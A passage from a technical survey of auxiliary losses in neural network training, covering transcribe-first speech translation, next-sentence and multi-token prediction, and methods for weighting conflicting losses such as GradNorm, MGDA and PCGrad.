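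Another explanation is the training data. If the transcripts in training are always correct and the translations can be worked out from the words alone, the audio adds nothing that would lower the loss. Dong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize*, addressed the first condition. They trained one copy of a speech language model on correct transcripts, and another by reinforcement learning on transcripts it wrote itself. For each recording, the second copy produced four responses, each with a transcript and a translation. The reward for each response was its translation quality plus 0.75 times its transcript accuracy, and training made responses more likely if they scored above the group's average.

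On the test set of CoVoST 2, a standard collection of translated speech, the copy trained on correct transcripts had a BLEU score of 32.6 and a word error rate of 7.2%. The copy trained by reinforcement learning did better on both, with 33.4 and 6.5%. A third copy, trained by reinforcement learning to translate directly, had a BLEU score of 31.7. When Dong and colleagues supplied the correct transcript, BLEU rose by 2.6 points for the first copy and 2.8 points for the second, so reinforcement learning did not reduce how much translation gained from a correct transcript.

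The tests of the reward also show that a worse transcript doesn't always mean a worse translation. Without the reward for transcript accuracy, the word error rate on validation data was 6.8% instead of 5.5%, but BLEU was almost the same (34.0 against 34.2), and a second measure of translation quality was slightly higher. As in the voice assistants, many of the additional word errors probably didn't affect the meaning.

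It is also possible that transcribing first helps mainly when translated speech is scarce. In *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs*, Pareras, Gállego and colleagues (2025) found that models that transcribed first scored about five BLEU points higher than direct ones when both had ordinary training data. They then used a language model to translate many existing transcripts, which gave them much more translated speech. The transcribe-first models translated best with 20% of the new data. With more, their translation scores fell and their word error rates rose. The fall was larger when the loss included the transcripts, which were repeated in the new data. The direct models kept improving, but even with all the new data they didn't reach the best transcribe-first score.

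The new translations were made from transcripts, so they contained no information about intonation. More such data can improve direct translation without training the model to use anything that a transcript leaves out. Pareras and colleagues suggest that training a model to use such cues may require translations annotated for them.

Access to the audio doesn't yet reliably make speech language models better than cascades. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that when the speech language model Ultravox and a matching cascade both misclassified a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. *Hearing to Translate* compared six speech language models with 16 other systems in 13 language pairs. Cascades were the most reliable overall, although the newest speech language models matched or beat them in some conditions. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026)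 reports that cascades far outperformed every system with audio input on speech with hesitations and false starts. The commercial models in that study translated automatic transcripts better than human transcripts in all eight languages.

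## Which extra prediction tasks help in pretraining language models?

The transcripts used to train a speech translator have to come from people or another model. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, needs no such labels, because the builders can hide a word in the text and train the network to predict it. They can make extra tasks from the same text just as easily, but it is harder to find one that teaches the network something new.

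### Next-sentence prediction

BERT, a transformer from Google, reads a passage in both directions at once. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on books and Wikipedia with two losses. The main loss trained the network to restore tokens (words or pieces of words) that the team had hidden or altered. The extra loss, next-sentence prediction, trained the network to tell, through a small output head, whether the second of two stretches of text followed the first in the corpus. It did in half the inputs, and in the rest it came from a random place in the corpus. The team hoped that this would help with tasks such as question answering, which depend on how two texts relate.

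BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy on its extra task, next-sentence prediction. When Devlin and colleagues left this task out of pretraining, accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question fell from 88.4% to 84.9%. Scores on four other benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

A year later, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) at Facebook and the University of Washington came to the opposite conclusion in *RoBERTa*. They retrained BERT without the extra loss and filled each input with continuous text from one document. Accuracy on RACE, a set of English exam questions from China, rose from 64.2% to 65.6%, and three of the other four scores also rose slightly. They suggest that the original test may have removed the loss but kept the paired inputs. In that case, half the inputs would still have joined two unrelated texts, with no loss that used the pairing. Because they changed the loss and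 the input format together, their result shows that the combination wasn't worth keeping but doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) explained in *ALBERT* why the task taught so little. A random text B usually comes from a different document, so its topic differs from A's. Topic is easy to recognise, and a network already learns much about it from predicting hidden words. They replaced the task with sentence-order prediction, in which A and B are always consecutive texts from the same document and the network has to tell whether they have been swapped. Topic no longer helps, because it is the same in either order.

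They then trained a small network in three ways and tested each version on both tasks. The last column is the average over five benchmarks.

| Extra task in training | Next-sentence accuracy | Order accuracy | RACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% | 61.7% | 79.0 |
| Next sentence | 90.5% | 52.0% | 62.3% | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9% | 86.5% | 64.0% | 80.1 |

The network trained on next-sentence prediction did no better than chance at telling which text came first. A low auxiliary loss shows only that the network can predict the label, and it may do so through a shortcut that bypasses the skill the task was meant to teach. Unlike the irrelevant extra tasks in the parity example, this task had a sensible label, but its negative examples were too easy. Testing the network on examples where the shortcut doesn't work, as Lan and colleagues did, can reveal this problem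 with little effort.

Sentence-order prediction improved results by only about one point on average. *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling* (2021) found that the largest ALBERT was the best of several pretrained models at judging the coherence of Wikipedia and CNN texts, and credited the sentence-order loss. But ALBERT also differed from the other models in architecture, and its accuracy dropped substantially when the test texts came from a different source than the training texts.

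### Predicting several tokens ahead

Models such as GPT and Llama read text from left to right and learn to predict the next token. Their usual loss is

L₁ = −Σ_t log P(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t)

where x_t is the token at position t. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next n tokens at every position:

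L_n = −Σ_t Σ_{i=1…n} log P_i(x_{t+i} | z_t)

Here z_t is the hidden state that the shared layers (the trunk) compute from the text up to position t. Each of the n heads has one transformer layer of its own, and head i predicts the token i places ahead. After "The cat sat on the", the first head should predict "mat", and the second should predict the token after "mat" without receiving "mat" as input. Ordinary generation needs only the first head.

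The team trained models of six sizes on computer code. The table shows the percentage of short programming problems from two benchmarks that the models solved on the first attempt.

| Parameters | MBPP, n = 1 | MBPP, n = 4 | HumanEval, n = 1 | HumanEval, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
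| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

The extra heads hurt the two smallest models and helped the largest. To keep the number of parameters equal, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one trunk layer for each head they added, so with n = 4 the model predicted the next token using three fewer layers. Losing those layers may explain part of the harm to small models, which have few layers to begin with, and it makes the gains in large models more impressive.

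Predicting four tokens at once worked best on these two benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters. For a model that read single bytes instead of tokens, predicting eight bytes worked best, and its MBPP score rose from 19.3% to 32.3%. A byte carries little information, so predicting only the next one often just means finishing a word.

The results on ordinary text were weaker. On six standard benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model did as well with n = 2 as with next-token prediction, and slightly worse with n = 4. Summaries improved a little, but the advantage shrank with more training data. On school mathematics problems, n = 2 helped after 200 billion tokens of training and hurt after 500 billion, and n = 4 was worse throughout. Further training a finished model, Llama 2, with four-token prediction did not significantly improve it.

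Gloeckle and colleagues offer what they call a speculative explanation for the gains. Some tokens are choice points, meaning that they are hard to predict and determine what follows, as when a programmer picks one of two algorithms. Suppose the model predicts the next n = 3 tokens from each position, and the next token is a choice point. All three predictions from the current position depend on the choice, as do two from one position earlier and one from two positions earlier. The choice point therefore affects six loss terms, while an ordinary token affects three. In general, a choice point affects n(n+1)/2 terms and an ordinary token affects n, so training puts relatively more weight on the choices.

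The same argument works with mutual information. Let H(X) be the average uncertainty about the next token in bits, let Y be the token after it, and let H(X|Y) be the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Then

H(X) = H(X|Y) + I(X;Y)

H(X) + H(Y) = H(X|Y) + 2I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

If we leave out the last term because it appears again at the next position, predicting two tokens doubles the weight on I(X;Y), the information that the next token shares with the one after it.

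A small experiment on children's stories suggests another benefit. The stories contained made-up two-token names, which a model could complete by looking up their earlier occurrences. Models with up to 30 million parameters learned to do this far better with two-token prediction, but the advantage was gone at 100 million parameters. This resembles the eavesdropping that Caruana described, where the main task uses a feature produced by an extra task. The extra task no longer helps if the model learns the feature without it.

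### How correct prefixes can teach a shortcut

In the parity experiments, teacher forcing made learning possible by giving the network correct earlier steps. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a task where teacher forcing has the opposite effect. Several separate paths lead away from a start node. The model receives the start node, a goal node at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of all the connections. It has to write out the path to the goal.

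Suppose one path runs 5, 8, 2, 7, another runs 5, 3, 9, 4, and the goal is 4. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct 3 when it has to predict 9, so it only needs to look up the single connection that leads on from 3. It can predict every later node the same way. Only the first step, choosing 3 over 8, requires looking ahead to the goal. Once the model has learned this lookup, the later nodes provide no more training signal for planning. It has to learn the whole search from the one token at the first step, which is as hard as learning the parity task from the final label alone.

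Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly. But on new graphs with d paths, they found the right path about one time in d, the rate of random guessing. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the models followed that path nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Writing the path backwards from the goal solved the problem, because each step is then a simple lookup.

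This doesn't contradict the parity theorems, because in those the intermediate results come before the answer that depends on them, while here the model has to output the first node before the steps that would justify it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct nodes in the input with identical placeholders, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The model usually couldn't fit even the training data. On some easier graphs, it did learn to solve new examples, starting with the nodes near the goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) says the method worked inconsistently, but still counts it as evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

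### DeepSeek-V3 and faster generation

The Chinese company DeepSeek used multi-token prediction in a model with 671 billion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes extra modules arranged in sequence instead of side by side, although the model itself has only one. It predicts the token two places ahead, starting from

h′_t = M[Norm(h_t); Norm(Emb(x_{t+1}))]

Here h_t is the main model's hidden state, Emb(x_{t+1}) is the vector for the next token, Norm rescales each, and the semicolon means concatenation. The learned matrix M maps the result back to the size of h_t. One transformer layer and the main model's output head then turn h′_t into a prediction of x_{t+2}.

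This module receives the correct next token during training, unlike the second head in Gloeckle and colleagues' design, so in principle it can use the same lookup trick as the path-finding models. But it has only one layer of its own, so h_t must still contain most of the information needed for the prediction. The loss on the extra token had a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

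DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models and removed the module before measuring. In the larger one, with 229 billion parameters, training with the module raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7%, the score on school mathematics from 72.3% to 74.0%, and the MBPP score only from 61.6% to 62.2%. The score on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gain there is about 15 problems. Both versions were trained on the same data, but the one with the module took longer to train because the module adds computation. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the comparison doesn't account for this.

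Anyone can read the module's predictions, but the main model doesn't use them to make its own. The module is a side head, because information flows to it from the main model and never back. As with any side head, a correct prediction doesn't show that the main model used the same information to choose the next token.

The module can also speed up generation through speculative decoding. Suppose the main model has just produced "mat" and the module guesses that a full stop comes next. The main model then processes "mat" and the guessed full stop in one pass, predicting the next token after each. If it also predicts a full stop after "mat", the program keeps the guess and gets a second token from the same pass, the one after the full stop. If not, the program discards the guess and uses the main model's prediction instead.

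Each pass therefore yields one token for certain and a second with probability p, the acceptance rate. At p = 0.85, 100 passes produce about 185 tokens instead of 100. If the extra work makes each pass 3% slower, generation is 1.85 / 1.03 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports acceptance rates of 80% to 90% and generation 1.8 times as fast.

If a model guesses three extra tokens per pass, and each guess is correct with probability p when the earlier ones are, it produces an average of 1 + p + p² + p³ tokens per pass, or about 3.2 at p = 0.85. Gloeckle and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model produced 3.5 tokens per pass on code and ran about three times as fast as it did when generating one token per pass.

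### Current use and newer variants

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with multi-token prediction, and says that Qwen, LongCat, Ling, MiniMax and Xiaomi's models use DeepSeek-style modules. Most of these developers are known for models with downloadable weights. Wide adoption is only weak evidence that the extra loss improves a model's answers, because developers might keep it just to speed up generation.

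Developers who want only faster output can add prediction heads to a model that is already trained. *AdaMTP* (2026) describes Medusa, which does this with a fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) explains that such methods often train only the new heads. In that case, the extra task speeds up the original model's output but does not otherwise improve the model.

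Teoh's own experiments measured how the loss affects next-token prediction. They used models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, three DeepSeek-style modules and a loss weight of 1. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The extra loss raised perplexity at every size, for example from 10.57 to 10.89 in the largest model. It also reduced that model's training speed by 21%, measured in tokens per second. Yet after further training on code without the modules, the model solved 40.9% of HumanEval problems within 64 attempts, compared with 39.0% for a model pretrained on next tokens alone.

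Teoh traces the harm to one part of the gradient. Let p be the module's probabilities for a token, q the main model's probabilities for the same token once it has read everything before it, and x the correct answer, with 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest. The gradient at the module's hidden state is

Wᵀ(p − x) = Wᵀ(p − q) + Wᵀ(q − x)

where W is the shared output matrix. Suppose the module gives the right token a probability of 0.1 and the main model gives it 0.3. The error of −0.9 splits into −0.2, which pulls the module towards the main model, and −0.7, which demands a certainty that even the main model lacks.

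In the experiments, the second part made up about 80% of the extra gradient reaching the shared layers and was much noisier than the first. A small step along the first part lowered the next-token loss, and a step along the second raised it. Removing the second part from the gradient that reaches the modules and shared layers lowered the largest model's perplexity to 10.74 and raised its HumanEval score to 43.9%. Perplexity was still slightly worse than without any extra loss.

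Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, argue that predicting the exact token several places ahead is too hard. Their models instead rank tokens by how soon they will appear, which takes only one extra output layer. With up to 7 billion parameters, these models did better overall on nine language benchmarks than models trained with next-token prediction or either of two forms of multi-token prediction. The ranking models also found paths in star-shaped graphs like Bachmann and Nagarajan's, where the other three methods failed.

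Even looser targets describe a whole stretch of text. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) discusses two methods of this kind. One predicts concepts that each cover several tokens, and the other predicts a summary of the text to come. The summary can be a list of the words that will occur, or features from a second model that reads the text backwards.

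## How should main and auxiliary losses be weighted when they conflict?

Teoh found that one part of the extra gradient from multi-token prediction lowered the next-token loss and another part raised it. Such conflicts can arise wherever two losses train the same layers. The simplest response is to pick a good fixed weight λ for the auxiliary loss. Researchers have proposed many methods that instead adjust the weights or gradients during training, but they still dispute whether these methods work better than a fixed weight.

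### Gradient conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, say that two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

cos φ = g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Here g₁·g₂ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

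Suppose a network has two shared weights, the main loss has the gradient g_main = (1, 0), and the auxiliary loss has the gradient (−1, 2). The cosine of the angle between the gradients is −1/√5, or about −0.45. A small step of size η against a combined gradient d reduces the main loss by about η × (g_main·d). If d is the plain sum of the two gradients, (0, 2), this reduction is about zero.

A negative cosine doesn't always have this effect. If the auxiliary gradient were half as long, (−0.5, 1), the cosine would be the same, but the sum would be (0.5, 1) and the main loss would still fall. Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, make this point with the identity

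g_main·(g_main + g_aux) = ‖g_main‖² + g_main·g_aux

The step raises the main loss only if the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. Yu and colleagues also consider conflict harmless by itself. They expect trouble when the conflicting gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high, so that the gradient changes quickly along the step. The step can then help the dominant task less, and hurt the other task more, than one would predict from the gradients.

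### Methods that balance several tasks

Most methods for weighting losses come from multitask learning, where every output matters. A robot may need both the distance and the type of each object it sees. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) showed how sensitive such networks can be to fixed weights. The depth error of a network trained to label street scenes and estimate depth ranged from 0.573 to 0.664 depending on the weights, compared with 0.640 for a network trained on depth alone.

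Their alternative, **uncertainty weighting**, learns the weights. For two tasks that predict numbers, the loss is

L = L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

Each σ is an estimate of the noise in its task, and training adjusts it along with the network. Without the logarithms, training could lower the loss by shrinking both weights towards zero. For a given L₁, the best value of σ₁² is L₁, so the task's weight is 1/(2L₁). A task with a loss of 4 gets a weight of 1/8, and if its loss falls to 0.25, its weight rises to 2. This method reduced the depth error to 0.533, but all the networks in the comparison used the same learning rate (the step size), which may not have suited every set of weights equally well.

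**GradNorm** adjusts the weights so that the tasks learn at similar speeds. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, measure the length of each task's weighted gradient, usually at the last shared layer, and move it towards the target

Ḡ × r_i^α

where Ḡ is the average length over all tasks. The number r_i is the share of its initial loss that task i still has, divided by the average share. If one task still has half its initial loss and another has a quarter, r is 1.33 for the first and 0.67 for the second. With α = 1, the slower task's target is twice as long. With α = 0, all gradients get the same length.

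On a set of indoor photographs, GradNorm had lower errors than equal weights on all three tasks. But training with fixed weights taken from a GradNorm run worked about as well, with slightly higher error for depth (0.939 against 0.925 metres) and slightly lower error for the other two tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding good weights rather than from changing them during training.

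Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, instead look for a step that lowers every loss. They adapt the **multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA)**, which Désidéri published in 2012, to multitask neural networks. It finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. For two tasks, this is αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ with

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, α is 0.75 and the average is (0.5, 0.5), which lowers both losses equally fast. If the shortest average is zero, no direction lowers all the losses to first order, and the method stops. Every Pareto optimal solution has this property, though some other points have it too. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution lowers one loss without raising another.

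**PCGrad**, the method of Yu and colleagues, changes the gradients only when they conflict. It removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g_i ← g_i − (g_i·g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j

In the example, this turns the auxiliary gradient (−1, 2) into (0, 2) and the main gradient (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.4). PCGrad adds the two to get (0.8, 2.4). *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to analyse in general.

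**UPGrad**, a later method that Khosrowshahli and colleagues tested, replaces each gradient with the nearest vector that conflicts with none of the original gradients, and then takes the average:

d = (1/M) Σ_m proj_C(g_m), where C = {x : g_m·x ≥ 0 for every task m}

Here M is the number of tasks and proj_C(g) is the vector in C closest to g. With two tasks, the result has the same direction as PCGrad's. With three or more, PCGrad removes conflicts one pair at a time and can reintroduce a conflict it has already removed, which UPGrad avoids.

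The table shows the results of these methods on the example. The middle columns show how fast each loss falls per unit of step size. The last column gives the fixed λ that would produce the same direction.

| Method | Combined gradient | Main loss | Auxiliary loss | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| GradNorm, α = 0 | (0.76, 1.24) | 0.76 | 1.71 | 0.45 |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
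| PCGrad | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | 4 | 0.6 |
| UPGrad | (0.4, 1.2) | 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 |

At this step, every method effectively chooses λ and a step length. The adaptive methods can improve on a well-chosen fixed weight only if the best λ changes substantially during training.

### When only the main task counts

If a transcript serves only to improve a translation, it doesn't matter whether the transcript gets worse. Methods that protect every task can then hold back the main one. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single weight θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². If θ starts at −20, both losses push it up until it reaches 0. After that, the main loss pushes it towards 10 while the auxiliary loss pulls it back towards 0.

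Training on the plain sum settles at θ = 5, where the main loss is 25. With small steps, MGDA and PCGrad stop at about θ = 0, where the main loss is 100, because no step from there can lower one loss without raising the other.

Du and colleagues propose **gating**, which adds the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine with the main gradient is at least zero. In the example, gating switches the auxiliary loss off at 0, and training continues to 10. A smoother version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by max(0, cos φ). Du and colleagues prove that this version converges to a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough, but not that it converges faster than training on the main loss alone.

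In one experiment, the main task was to recognise handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to recognise rotated digits. The table shows error rates on the main task, averaged over ten runs.

| Rotation | Main task alone | Plain sum | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.14% | 2.19% | 2.11% |
| 45° | 2.15% | 2.36% | 2.10% |
| 90° | 2.17% | 2.41% | 2.26% |
| 135° | 2.11% | 2.50% | 2.37% |
| 180° | 2.20% | 2.23% | 2.21% |

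Gating always beat the plain sum, but it never beat the main task alone by more than the variation between runs. It helped more clearly in a small navigation game, where an agent could imitate a teacher trained on a version of the game with additional rewards. Agents scored slightly over 1 point whether they learned from the game alone or added an imitation loss without gating, while gated agents averaged 3. But when the teacher was perfect for the game, adding the imitation loss without gating worked better than gating it. Gradients from small samples are noisy, so gating sometimes switched off a useful loss.

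A high cosine similarity between the main and auxiliary gradients doesn't prove that the auxiliary task is useful. If the two gradients always pointed the same way, adding the auxiliary one would only lengthen the step. Du and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to gradients that agree only partly, because the network can then learn features from the auxiliary loss that the main task needs later.

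It is also possible to **learn the auxiliary weights** by their effect on new examples. Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, set aside some of the training data and choose the weights φ that minimise the main loss on it:

φ* = argmin_φ L_held-out(W*(φ)), where W*(φ) = argmin_W [L_main(W) + Σ_j φ_j L_j(W)]

The network's own weights W learn from the remaining data with all the losses. In practice, the method alternates between several updates of W and one update of φ. To update φ, it estimates how the trained network would change if an auxiliary weight rose slightly. For a single auxiliary loss with a weight near zero, the held-out loss changes at the rate

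−∇L_held-out · H⁻¹ ∇L_aux

where H describes the curvature of the training loss. If this is negative, adding a little of the auxiliary loss should help. The comparison resembles gating, but it uses held-out data and corrects for curvature, so it measures generalisation more directly.

The usual alternative is to try many combinations of weights. Testing every combination of ten possible weights for each of five auxiliary losses would take 100,000 training runs. Navon and colleagues report that learned weights consistently did better than competing methods, mainly on tasks with little data. They also warn that even a simple learned auxiliary loss can overfit the held-out examples.

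**Annealing** lowers the auxiliary weight on a schedule, often to zero. In the example with θ, the combined loss is lowest at θ = 10/(1 + λ), which moves from 5 to 10 as λ falls from 1 to 0. Wang and colleagues used annealing in their eight-layer image classifier, and Gülçehre and Bengio dropped their hints early in training.

Annealing suits an auxiliary task that helps early and hurts later. Du and colleagues observed this pattern when an agent learned the video game Breakout with an imperfect teacher. A constant imitation loss sped up learning at first, but the agent then levelled off well below one trained only on the game. Switching the loss off once the cosine similarity between the two losses' gradients fell below a threshold kept the fast start and let the agent keep improving. An annealing schedule doesn't require measuring gradients, but its designer has to guess when the auxiliary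 task will stop helping. Du and colleagues add that some auxiliary losses may hurt at first and help later, in which case the weight should rise.

### Two studies that favoured fixed weights

In 2022, two groups compared the elaborate methods with carefully trained baselines. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) gave every loss a weight of 1 and relied on standard regularisation, such as dropout and a penalty on large network parameters. It compared this baseline with methods including MGDA, PCGrad and one that draws new random loss weights at every step. The four benchmarks were overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces (CelebA), street scenes (Cityscapes) and a set of simulated robot tasks.

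No method consistently beat the plain sum of the losses, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. CelebA had only three runs per method, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum to train on CelebA. Learning 50 robot tasks took 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the elaborate methods work partly as regularisers. When they removed all other regularisation on CelebA, the plain sum overfitted sooner, but with early stopping it matched the other methods. MGDA can halt at points where the summed loss could still fall, as in the example with θ, and this may limit overfitting much as early stopping does.

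In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the weights instead. In their main experiments, they trained a model to translate English into two languages, starting with French and Chinese. They kept the model small to make the tasks compete. To find the best trade-offs available with fixed weights, they tried nine weightings with each of six learning rates, for a total of 54 training runs per language pair.

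For French and Chinese, MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two other methods gave results on the same trade-off curve as fixed weights. The weights these methods assigned hardly changed during most runs. For French and Romanian, which had far less data, a split of about 30 to 70 gave the best test results for both languages. The elaborate methods assigned nearly equal weights and did significantly worse.

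MGDA also slowed training from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. Quadrupling the number of layers slowed training less and improved both translations.

Xin and colleagues blame poorly tuned baselines for many of the gains in earlier papers. Trying only three learning rates, as was common, caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. They also collected published error rates on CelebA:

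| Source of the figures | Fixed weights | MGDA | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62% | 8.25% | – |
| Yu and colleagues | – | 8.95% | 8.69% |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1% | 9.78% | 9.07% |
| Xin and colleagues, test data | 9.23% | 9.53% | 9.35% |
| Xin and colleagues, validation data | 8.73% | 9.24% | 8.89% |

MGDA's error varies by 1.5 points between papers, which is more than the methods differ from each other in either of the 2022 studies. Some of the lower figures may come from validation data, which researchers also use to choose the best model.

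The two studies have different results for equal weights on Cityscapes, where the loss for labelling objects is about ten times as large as the loss for depth. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive, but most of the best models in Xin and colleagues' study gave the labelling loss a weight below 0.2. Both studies measured performance on every task, and neither tested gating or learned auxiliary weights, so they are only indirect evidence about cases where only one task matters.

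### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot reach

Minimizing a fixed weighted sum of losses can miss some Pareto-optimal solutions, whatever the weights. Suppose a network can reach only three solutions, with losses of (0, 4), (4, 0) and (3, 3) on two tasks. The third is Pareto optimal, since each of the others is worse on one task. But if the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 3, while one of the others always has a sum of 2 or less, so no choice of weights makes the third solution the best. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) describes this failure on non-convex trade-off curves.

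Some other objectives can reach such points. Minimising the larger of the two losses would select (3, 3). Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, another method in Khosrowshahli and colleagues' comparison, makes this differentiable by minimising

μ log Σ_m exp(λ_m(L_m − z_m)/μ)

where z_m is a reference value for each loss. As μ approaches zero, only the largest weighted difference matters.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that fixed weights can miss some Pareto optimal solutions even in simple networks. They studied two-layer linear networks with either one hidden unit or one fewer hidden unit than tasks. Under mild assumptions, fixed weights can reach every Pareto optimal solution in these networks only if the tasks' ideal predictions satisfy a strict condition on their correlations, which rarely holds with many tasks.

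They then trained a network with one hidden unit to predict the forces in three joints of a robot arm, using 100,000 random sets of loss weights. The solutions clustered around ones that predicted only one or two of the forces well, while MGDA found balanced solutions that none of the weightings had produced.

This doesn't overturn the 2022 results, which Hu and colleagues say they don't aim to refute. If a network has enough capacity to do its best on all tasks at once, there is no trade-off and any positive weights will do. Modern networks may often be close to this. The solutions a weighted sum can't reach are also ones that balance the tasks. In the case with one hidden unit, Hu and colleagues show that a weighted sum can reach the best result for any single task, which is what matters when the other losses are auxiliary. The theory concerns training losses, though, and a network can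 reach the lowest main training loss without an auxiliary loss. Auxiliary losses are usually added to speed up learning or improve generalisation, which the trade-off curve doesn't describe.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Fixed weights have since regained much of their reputation. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which they matched or beat more elaborate methods, and treats the computation needed to find good weights as the main open problem. It uses measurements from those methods to choose the weights within a single training run. *AHA* (2025), which describes a system for detecting highlights in video, justifies its fixed weights by citing such comparisons and the smaller amount of computation per training step.

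Equal weights remain risky when losses have different units. In a small test in *SIMS* (2026), multiplying one of two losses by ten made training with equal weights drift towards that task. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) uses MGDA while MGDA's direction is stable and switches to fixed weights when small gradient errors could change that direction a lot.

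The November 2026 study by Khosrowshahli and colleagues comes closest to the auxiliary-loss setting because each of its networks has one task and several losses. The elaborate methods increased training time by 2% to 64%, and their results varied widely. In a test with 100 image classes, some much rarer than others, giving each class equal weight raised accuracy from 39.0% to 42.5%. UPGrad raised it only slightly further, to 42.9%, and one version of MGDA lowered it to 29.2%. For a network that modifies molecules, treating three rewards separately raised the share of molecules that met all three criteria from 23.5% to 54.1%.

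They also trained a network to compress and reconstruct photographs of faces, and measured the result by FID, a distance between real and reconstructed images (lower is better). FID was 79.0 with fixed weights, 296.2 with plain MGDA, and 46.6 with a version of MGDA that first rescales the losses. But the rescaled version moved in the same direction as fixed weights throughout training and differed only in step length, so a better learning rate might have had the same effect.

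Another image model in the study had three basic losses and was also tested with two auxiliary losses for edges and fine detail. With fixed weights, adding the auxiliary losses worsened the FID from 14.7 to 17.2. With UPGrad, the model with all five losses reached 13.3, better than either fixed-weight version, although UPGrad harmed the model with only the three basic losses. Whether the auxiliary losses helped therefore depended on the method for combining the gradients. However, both auxiliary losses had a weight of 1, so smaller fixed weights might also have prevented the harm.

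## Can each layer be trained by its own loss alone?

Two losses can conflict only if they train the same layers. Local training rules this out by dividing a network into blocks, giving each block its own loss, and blocking all gradients between blocks. For block k,

h_k = F_k(sg(h_{k−1}))

L_k = ℓ(g_k(h_k), y)

Here F_k is the block, h_k its output, y the target, and sg the stop-gradient function that HRM also uses. The small auxiliary network g_k makes the block's prediction and is discarded after training. The last block trains on the ordinary final loss. This is the limiting case of intermediate supervision because the lower layers receive no gradients from the final loss, whereas in deep supervision they do.

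### Memory, parallel training and the brain

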